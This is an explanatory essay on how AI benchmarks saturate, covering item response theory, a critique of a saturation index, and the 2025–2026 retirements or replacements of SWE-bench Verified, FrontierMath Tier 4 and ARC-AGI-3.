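A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The question's discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of right and wrong answers, without using the text of the questions. It rates a question as difficult if the systems that get it right are mostly those that do well on other questions.

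A three-parameter version adds the chance of guessing correctly. *Position* (2023), which argues that AI evaluation should learn from how we test people, gives the example of a question about anorexia nervosa that takes very little medical knowledge to answer.

Questions that are much too easy hardly distinguish between systems. Suppose a = 1, and one system is half a unit below a question's difficulty and another is half a unit above. They have a 38% and a 62% chance of answering correctly, a gap of 24 points. If both systems improve by four units, their chances become 97.1% and 98.9%. They are still one unit apart in ability, but the expected gap in their scores is now only 1.8 points. On a test like DROP, where perhaps 2.4% of the reference answers are wrong, label noise could easily hide a gap that small.

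The usual measure of what an answer reveals about a system's ability is called information. The slope of the curve is a × p(1 − p), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives

information = a²p(1 − p)

The total information is the sum of the information from each question, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that total. The table shows how many questions with a = 1 are needed for a standard error of 0.1.

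| System's ability above the question's difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 952 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,214 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 5,662 |

Measuring a system four units above the questions therefore takes about 14 times as many questions as measuring a system at their level with the same precision. Questions four units too hard are equally uninformative. This is why *AI Evaluation* (2014) recommends choosing questions to suit the system, giving harder ones to a system that has succeeded on easy ones.

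Questions with higher discrimination become uninformative faster as systems improve. If a = 2, a question provides 1.0 unit of information about a system at its level but only 0.0013 about a system four units above, so the last row would need about 750 times as many questions as the first. A test made of such questions would rank systems very well for a while, then quite suddenly stop doing so as the systems moved above its level.

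### Faulty questions on the SQuAD leaderboard

In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of model to SQuAD's leaderboard. They used it to check how reliable the rankings were and to find overfitting, informative questions and errors in the answer key. They did not want to replace leaderboards.

A table of right and wrong answers can reveal a bad reference answer because better systems should be more likely to get a sound question right. If stronger systems do worse on a question than weaker ones, its estimated discrimination is negative, and the reference answer is probably wrong. DROP's trade-fair question could show this pattern, because a system that just subtracts the dates matches the wrong reference answer, while one that counts the days correctly doesn't.

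This method works only if the top systems' answers differ from the answer key. If those systems have learned to reproduce an error in the key, the question looks like an ordinary difficult one. The method therefore misses the error, as do audits that check only the questions models get wrong.

The simplest models also give each system a single ability score, though a system might be excellent at finding names and poor at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses existing scores to put many AI systems and benchmarks on a common scale, acknowledges that a single number is too simple but argues that the rankings are still plausible. They also require very few resources to produce.

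### Which datasets still separated strong models in 2021

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used the three-parameter version to compare 29 English datasets. They tested 18 models, from small ones trained on a million words to RoBERTa and ALBERT, then among the strongest available. They saved each model at five stages of its training on a dataset, which gave 90 responses to each question. Including weak and half-trained models helps because a question's curve is hard to estimate from strong models alone.

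Vania and colleagues' main measure, "locally estimated headroom", is the slope of a question's curve at the ability of the best model, a large version of ALBERT. If the curve is still steep there, a slightly better model should have a noticeably better chance of answering correctly. They compared datasets by the headroom of the question at the 75th percentile in each.

The datasets with the most headroom were Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO. Quoref is a reading test in SQuAD's format whose questions require working out which words refer to the same person or thing. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time. SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank were largely saturated. SNLI and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another, and CommitmentBank is the SuperGLUE task about what speakers believe.

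The table covers four reading datasets. The scores are exact match, except for QuAIL, a multiple-choice test scored by accuracy.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | People | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | 78.7 | 93.0 | Among the three datasets with the most headroom |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 | Many very difficult questions; high discrimination |
| NewsQA | 57.8 | 46.5 | Many very difficult questions; high discrimination |
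| QuAIL | 73.3 | – | Many very difficult questions |

RoBERTa was well ahead of people on SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, yet both still contained some of the most difficult questions in the study. On CommitmentBank, people were still 5.3 points ahead of RoBERTa, even though the test had little room left to separate models. Across the 22 datasets with human scores, the correlation between headroom and the gap between people and RoBERTa was only 0.21, so whether models have passed the human baseline is a poor guide to whether a test can still separate them.

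A hard question isn't necessarily useful, however. For about 16% of the NewsQA questions, no model's answer was marked correct. Some of these may be good questions that were too hard for the models of 2021, but others probably have reference answers that no sensible reader would give. The models' answers alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

The five datasets that use SQuAD's format of selecting a span from the passage had the highest discrimination. Vania and colleagues thought this might be because there are so many possible spans, and they warned that high discrimination didn't make the format the best test of understanding.

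Their measure also doesn't account for the number of questions in a dataset. The CommitmentBank test set had only 28, so each question was worth 3.6 points. So few questions couldn't reliably separate two good models, no matter how steep the curves were.

The results appear reasonably stable. When Vania and colleagues left out the four strongest models and repeated the analysis, the new headroom scores correlated at 0.955 with the old ones. But headroom is always relative to the best model of the time. HellaSwag was one of the most useful datasets in 2021, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that became less informative as models improved.

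### An index from five scores

Item response theory needs a record of every answer, which many leaderboards don't publish, so researchers who want to cover many benchmarks usually have to work from total scores. In 2022 Ott and colleagues did this for thousands of benchmarks by tracking the best result over time. A curve of best results can show that progress has stopped, but it omits the runners-up, so it can't show whether the top systems are distinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that the 2022 survey didn't define saturation numerically or analyse its causes.

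Their own index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They chose five because most of the benchmarks had results for only about five to seven recent, capable models. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace the number of questions, n, with a smaller "effective" number, n^α, with α normally set to 0.5. This is the square root of n, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as one with 100.
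2. Calculate the standard error of the gap between first and fifth place: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α].
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

If the top five systems have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As their scores spread out, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low", and anything lower "very low".

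Math-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is one of their examples. The best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The effective number of questions is √500, or about 22, which gives

SE = √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4] ≈ 0.034

R = 0.010 / 0.034 ≈ 0.30

S = exp(−0.30²) ≈ 0.92

So Math-500 has very high saturation.

### The sixty benchmarks

To choose the benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues went through the 190 used in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that were text-only, appeared in at least five reports, and had clear scoring and an up-to-date leaderboard. They then added some from highly cited papers and others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, and a second person checked every entry.

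The final 60 include SQuAD 2.0, RACE, DROP, BoolQ and QuALITY, as well as the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections. The sample isn't representative of benchmarks in general, because the selection strongly favors famous ones that developers still report from habit over those they had abandoned before 2022.

The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 at 0.9 or higher. Akhtar and colleagues cited the 29 as evidence that saturation is widespread. In their slides for the ICML machine-learning conference, they noted that static lists of benchmarks in government rules may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them fast enough.

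### Does a test with 10,000 questions count as 100?

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the best system scores 95% and the fifth best 94%. With α = 0.5, the index is 0.91, which is very high saturation. With α = 1, which uses the real number of questions, the same scores are 3.1 standard errors apart and the index is below 0.001, which is very low saturation.

The table repeats the calculation for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail: Math-500; LiveBench, a regularly updated mixed test; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It also includes BoolQ, using scores from *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, the 2023 audit of SuperGLUE.

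| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with α = 0.5 | Index with α = 1 | Gap in standard errors with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,245 | 1.9 | 0.88 | below 0.001 | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
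| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

Akhtar and colleagues ran a similar check on all 60 benchmarks. Only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same category when α changed from 0.5 to 1. Raising α can only lower the index, so the total of 29 could only have gone down.

The 60-benchmark study keeps α at 0.5 for two reasons. First, the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and α = 1 would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and "artificially low" saturation. Second, the order of the benchmarks hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings. The study also describes the categories as summaries of a continuous score rather than strict thresholds, and reports that most benchmarks that changed category moved only to a neighbouring one.

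The rank correlation supports using the index to study which kinds of benchmark are more saturated than others. It doesn't support the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated, because that share depends on where each benchmark's index falls relative to 0.7.

The argument about large tests is weaker. A test with 100,000 questions can detect smaller differences than one with 100, so its standard error should be much smaller. A better reason for some discount is that questions about the same passage aren't fully independent. QuALITY, for example, has 20 questions per text. If results on questions about the same text had a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction would divide the number of questions by 2.9, reducing 2,000 questions to about 690, whereas taking the square root reduces them to 45.

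The discount also leads to some odd conclusions in the paper. It describes TruthfulQA's 6.7-point gap as larger than the uncertainty, although its own standard error for that gap is 8.6 points. For Humanity's Last Exam, the gap is 11.4 points and the standard error is 9.3. The paper's rule is that systems are statistically indistinguishable if the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors, so this benchmark can't separate its top five either. Yet the paper says the benchmark has strong discriminative power, which is surely correct but fits α = 1, not α = 0.5.

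Switching to α = 1 wouldn't fix the index, though. Suppose five systems are equally good and make independent errors. Their scores will still differ by chance, and with α = 1 the gap between first and fifth will average about 1.6 standard errors. The index would reach 0.7 only about one time in 40, so a perfectly saturated benchmark would usually get a "low" rating. Math-500 may be an example. Its gap of 1.4 standard errors is well within what chance would produce, but with α = 1 its index is only 0.14.

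The categories therefore fit α = 0.5 better than α = 1, at least for tests of ordinary size. A better method would use the real number of questions and calculate how often five equally good systems would score at least as far apart as the observed five. This would happen about 5% of the time for BoolQ, which is borderline, most of the time for LiveBench and Math-500, and almost never for Humanity's Last Exam.

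SQuAD 2.0 is clearly saturated with either setting of α. Its top three exact-match scores are within a tenth of a point of each other on 8,862 questions. An index based on those three scores would be above 0.99 with α = 0.5 and about 0.95 or higher with α = 1.

### An index without a ceiling

The study's definition of saturation requires a benchmark's top systems to be both indistinguishable and near the ceiling, but its index measures only how close those systems are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best system is always at the ceiling, even if it scores 30%.

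For example, if the five best systems on a 1,000-question test score between 60% and 61%, the index is 0.99. The test then falls in the "very high saturation" category, although its scores have only stagnated. LiveBench also has an index of 0.99, the highest of the five benchmarks that the paper works through, although its leading models score only about 79%.

Being near the ceiling lowers the index slightly. The standard error is largest for scores around 50% and shrinks towards 100%, so the same gap counts for more when systems are close to perfect. Math-500 has a lower index than LiveBench, at 0.92, because its top five scores are between 98% and 99%. Those scores are about as close together as LiveBench's, and Math-500 has half as many questions, which would otherwise give it a higher index.

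Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index at a low score shows "model-level saturation", which may disappear when a new kind of model arrives. They also explain that reliable estimates of the ceiling are rare, which is a fair reason to leave it out of an index meant for 60 benchmarks. But the headline figure then combines saturated benchmarks with stagnated ones. It would be more accurate to say that the top five scores on each of the 29 benchmarks were close together.

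Where a benchmark has an estimated ceiling, reporting it next to the index would help. BoolQ's best systems are already about level with its estimated ceiling, so a new model has little room to do better, even if the differences among the five are real.

Even with a good estimate of the ceiling, a high score can mean different things for different systems. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's ability only if someone has validated it for that kind of system. A model trained on 130,319 SQuAD 2.0 questions and a general chatbot that had never seen the dataset might both score 93, but the chatbot's score would be much better evidence that it could answer questions in another format. Schmon therefore treats saturation as evidence about whether the benchmark is still valid, as well as a sign that researchers need a harder one.

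### Age and the number of questions

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and its number of questions are the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the evidence for age is thin. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60 between these groups. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between the percentages would be about 15 points, which is larger than the 11.6-point difference.

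The trend with age is modest and not statistically significant, though the paper calls it "directionally consistent". Age probably has some effect, given how systems overtook SQuAD and GLUE. The more striking result is that so many of the newest benchmarks were already in the saturated group.

The age trend also can't establish a cause. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their systems for a fixed test, but they say their data can't confirm this. Older benchmarks were also written for weaker systems, so more of their questions are far too easy for current models. Under item response theory, that alone would lead to saturation, even if no developer had looked at the test. Miller and colleagues found that SQuAD systems did almost as well on new Wikipedia questions, which is some evidence for this simpler explanation.

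The finding about the number of questions partly follows from how the index is calculated. Suppose the top five systems on a test score from 88% to 90%. The index is 0.96 (very high saturation) if the test has 400 questions, but 0.66 (moderate) if it has 40,000. So larger tests would tend to have a lower index even if their top systems were no further apart.

That is justified, because larger tests can detect smaller differences, and the researchers' advice to write more questions is sound. But the result doesn't show that large benchmarks last longer in any other sense. Adding questions doesn't raise the ceiling, and if they are all four units too easy, each adds very little information. The researchers could test whether size has a separate effect by checking whether larger tests also have wider gaps in raw scores.

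The study also fitted a statistical model that predicts the index from all the recorded properties together. The model accounted for 88% of the variation, but a chart in the paper lists 20 coefficients for only 60 benchmarks. In an ordinary regression of that size, 20 random, irrelevant properties would be expected to account for about a third of the variation. The built-in effect of test size would account for some more. The 88% figure therefore doesn't show how well the model would predict the saturation of a new benchmark.

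### Private test sets and expert authors

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test data, and they reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But their study included so few private benchmarks that it could easily have missed a large effect, even if keeping test data private does slow saturation. A June 2026 copy of the paper lists 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones, while a later version lists 56 and 4. If half of 8 private benchmarks were saturated, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. With 4, the range would be about 7% to 93%.

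Akhtar and colleagues' practical advice is more cautious and easier to defend. They recommend that benchmark creators not rely on secrecy alone. SQuAD's test set was hidden, yet systems still passed the human baseline and converged. Secrecy is meant to make scores trustworthy by stopping systems from learning the answers in advance, but it can't stop them from getting better at the task. A private test and a public one might therefore saturate equally fast, with only the private test's scores reflecting real ability.

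Several other features had no clear effect either. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age.

Akhtar and colleagues state in their conference abstract that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. In the full paper, they conclude only that expert design "may improve robustness". The crowdsourced benchmarks were older, although the expert-curated ones were also less saturated at similar ages. The comparison is fairly small, with 24 expert-curated benchmarks and 18 crowdsourced ones.

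Expert authors might help because, under item response theory, a question gives the most information when its difficulty is close to the ability of the system being tested. A crowd worker with a minute or two per question will mostly write questions that are easy for current models, while an expert can write some that are closer to the level of the best systems. On this view difficulty is what matters, so crowd workers who had time and a model to beat might do as well, as they did for AdversarialQA.

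Esposito and Zhang turn this into an economic model in which a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems, and less useful if developers have already trained on it or something similar. They assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. In the model, keeping a benchmark useful therefore gets more expensive as systems improve. The assumption is plausible for graduate-level science, where few people can write the questions. It is less obviously true of reading, since an ordinary person can make a question harder by choosing a longer text, as QuALITY did.

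### Records of individual answers

The index also depends on the quality of the leaderboards it uses. Akhtar and colleagues call this the main obstacle to their planned live monitor of saturation. Leaderboards often omit new models or use different settings, and developers choose which results to report. An inactive leaderboard can look saturated for years. The top three entries on SQuAD 2.0 all date from 2021, so their close scores are weak evidence of whether the test could separate the models of 2026.

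Small data errors can also matter. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Akhtar and colleagues list a best score of 87.7%, a fifth-best score of 82.9% and 564 questions, but the set has 198. With α = 1, the gap between the two scores would be 2.3 standard errors on 564 questions but only 1.4 on 198, so the correction changes whether the top five look distinguishable. With α = 0.5, the index is high either way, at 0.80 with 564 questions and 0.88 with 198.

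Publishing each system's answer to each question would let researchers compare two systems on the questions that only one of them got right, which is more precise than treating their scores as independent. It would also show whether the remaining errors were concentrated on a few suspicious questions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository for such question-level results. As a demonstration, the paper fits an item response model to three datasets, including GPQA Diamond and Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game. Wordle Arena's items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty. The paper concludes that GPQA may soon go from hard to saturated, while Wordle Arena will probably keep producing items that challenge new models.

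## SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: how benchmarks were retired or replaced in 2025 and 2026

None of the organisations behind the best-known benchmark retirements of 2026 relied on a saturation index. OpenAI stopped using the coding test SWE-bench Verified when the best score was about 81%, because it had found faulty items and signs that models had seen the answers. Epoch AI called its hardest mathematics test saturated once AI models had collectively solved every problem. Whether the ARC-AGI puzzles are saturated depends on what the human baseline means and on how much of its own earlier thinking a model can keep.

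### SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem is a real request to fix something in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. It gets credit only if the changed code passes every test in two hidden sets, one for the fix and one to check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

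By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the record rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the models or the test were to blame. It took 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

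- In 49, the tests insisted on a detail that the request didn't mention. One set of tests needed a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One request described a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside information, and the other 418 were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. But models sometimes had inside information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on a test of 500. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. Solving a task this way is the coding equivalent of matching a wrong reference answer on a reading-comprehension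 test.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini recited a fix, including its line numbers, when given only the task's ID. The published examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some answers, but OpenAI gave no count of the affected tasks, so it is unclear how much this raised their scores.

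The engineers audited problems that o3 tended to fail, so they were unlikely to find tests that accept wrong fixes. Relabelling only the reading questions that models miss has the same limitation.

OpenAI made the decision alone, although it urged other developers to follow. It had created the test and knew it well, but it also sells models that compete on it. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its checks of that test found fewer and milder signs that models had already seen the problems, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. Epoch AI still runs the old test and lists results for 484 of its 500 problems on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the test "Flawed".

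### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, had 50 research-level problems, written mostly by professors and postdocs. All but two were private.

The best score at launch was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On 11 May 2026, Epoch posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch released a revised version a month later, which addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

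Of the original 50 problems, 19 were flawed. If correct solutions to these would have scored zero, a perfect mathematician would have got only about 62% on the first version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then be a better result than it looked, and part of the later rise would be due to the repairs. On the revised problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, by OpenAI's own count.

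Epoch declared the tier saturated for a slightly different reason. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that Astra had solved the only problem no model had solved before. Every problem had now been solved by at least one model in at least one attempt.

That rule is lenient. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs but eight in total, because the two sets differed. If ten models each had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 41 problems, there would be a 96% chance that every problem was solved by at least one model, even though a typical score would be 50%. The leniency doesn't matter much here, because Astra solved all but one of the problems by itself. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution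 was close to his own. This is some evidence that Astra had the ability the problem was meant to test.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, so it is reasonable to worry that it trained its models on the answers. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 11 of the 20 it didn't, the opposite of what you'd expect from such training. A similar breakdown for Astra would be useful.

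Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had already introduced a harder test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has $300 of computing per problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This avoids wrong reference answers, although the Lean translation of a problem could still be wrong. Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Astra solved those two in all ten of its attempts at them, counting extra runs with bigger budgets, which suggests that its lead was not just luck. The highest achievable score is unknown, and there is no human score for comparison because no human had solved any of the problems.

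### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) gave several reasons in *ARC-AGI-2* for replacing that version. A preview of OpenAI's o3 had reached 88%, and brute-force search could solve nearly half of the private tasks. Organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and disclosed about 10,000 scores on them. Adaptive overfitting is a much bigger danger here than it was on SQuAD because the test is so small. For example, if 100 systems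 would each get half of all possible tasks right, and their errors are independent, the best score on 100 tasks will be about 12 points too high.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in person. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries, so the leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 100%.

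No person scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* pointed out that each task in the set used to rank models was tried by nine or ten people and solved by about 4.8 of them on average. That puts the average person's score at about 53% or lower, which GPT-5.2 roughly matched with 52.9%.

The two-solver rule can make a very hard task look easy. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a task, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten people will solve it, which gives the panel full marks. This rule is far more generous than the majority votes on SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE, because most of those ten people would probably get the task wrong.

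Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games that have no instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. About ten people tried each candidate game, again in 90-minute paid sessions, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. On that basis, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims that people can solve 100% of the games. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

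Scores on version 3 also depend on efficiency. For each level, the scoring program divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

ARC-AGI-3 originally used the second-best player on each level as its human baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this changed to the median player in April 2026 because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. ARC Prize also raised the cap on credit for beating the baseline. It says this added only about half a point to scores, but it republished fifteen of the games at the same time. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparing results from before and after the change mixes the effects of the model, the games and the scoring.

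The median includes only people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't lower it. The table shows how much the human figures depend on what is counted.

| Version | Human figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% and 98% | Two people's scores on the private tasks |
| 2 | 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 2 | 66% | Attempts at individual test grids that succeeded |
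| 2 | About 53% or lower | The forum post's estimate for an average person on the ranking set |
| 3 | 100% | Games that at least two people completed |
| 3 | 42% | Plays of the 25 public games in which the person finished (145 of 342) |
| 3 | 48% | OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score on the public games |

### One model, two scores

The last figure in the table comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In July 2026 the company investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. The official test setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest part of the game's record when it got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the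 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard setup is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the adapted setup.

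Comparing scores from different setups can exaggerate the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard setup, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement in two months.

In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100% with the adapted setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. The test is therefore saturated on the adapted setup but not on the standard one, where a different model leads.

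ARC Prize argues that the standard setup treats every developer alike and that a truly general system shouldn't need special help. The concern about special help was reasonable, since in earlier tests a custom program raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0.0% on another. But keeping a model's reasoning between moves isn't tailored to particular games. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapted setup is the fairer comparison with people. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions.

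Astra probably outscored a typical member of the public on either setup, although only the adapted setup brought it up to the official baseline. Its 62.7% is already above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, and that estimate is for the public games, which are easier for people than the private ones Astra played.

ARC Prize accepted the result, writing that Astra "clears this bar", but it had said from the start that saturating the test wouldn't prove human-level general intelligence. It has no successor to the test ready, but is considering tests of AI self-improvement and open-ended innovation. The competition for version 2 is in its final year.

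### What developers still report

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also used the word "saturates" for FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. It most prominently featured tests of mathematics, science, games and work on a computer.

Other developers' 2026 reports still include some reading tests, such as DROP in DeepSeek's and LongBench v2 in Alibaba's. Leading models still scored differently on LongBench v2, but DeepSeek's own models scored almost the same on DROP, so a test's presence in a report doesn't show that it is still useful.

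A developer's silence is even harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified when the record was 80.9%, and we know only from its explanation that it did so because of faults and exposure rather than scores near 100%. A developer that gives no explanation might have dropped a test because its model did badly, because the test was expensive to run, or because customers had stopped caring about it. For example, ARC Prize's results contain no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Opus 5.5, although the smaller Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, and the missing score isn't evidence that Opus had saturated the test. To establish saturation, you need recent scores from several strong models on the same setup and some idea of the ceiling.

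Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't sell a model. Its 2021 edition tracked human parity on SQuAD rather than saturation, although the top score on SQuAD 2.0 kept rising for more than two years after parity. By 2024 the index listed SQuAD and SuperGLUE among the tests that models had saturated, and it cited harder new ones, including the original SWE-bench. Less than two years later, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of that test.

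### Keeping an old test to catch regressions

Programmers keep running old tests after the code passes them, because a later change might break something that used to work. SWE-bench's second set of hidden tests checks for this kind of breakage. A saturated benchmark can similarly reveal a decline in a model's performance, even though it can't reveal much improvement.

Epoch makes a version of this argument for its Erdős problems. Solutions will eventually enter training data, so a later model's success will mean less. If a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, that presumably still counts against it, but a single failure on a hard problem may be bad luck. Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in two of four attempts, and two others in only one of three.

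A large, easy test is better for this purpose. If a model gets 99% of 1,000 questions right and its successor gets 97%, the fall is more than three standard errors, even if you treat the two sets of errors as independent. ARC-AGI-1 also works well. Ten releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have scored exactly 98.5% on it, probably because they have all reached the same ceiling, so a new flagship model that scored 90% would stand out. The test also still separates weaker models, with scores as low as 22.7% for one Nvidia release in October 2026.

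SWE-bench Verified would be a worse choice, because a model that had memorised the fixes could keep passing after its programming ability had deteriorated. A developer also has to keep the setup the same, whichever test it uses. Moving Astra from the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup to the standard one would look like a 37-point regression, even though the model had not changed.
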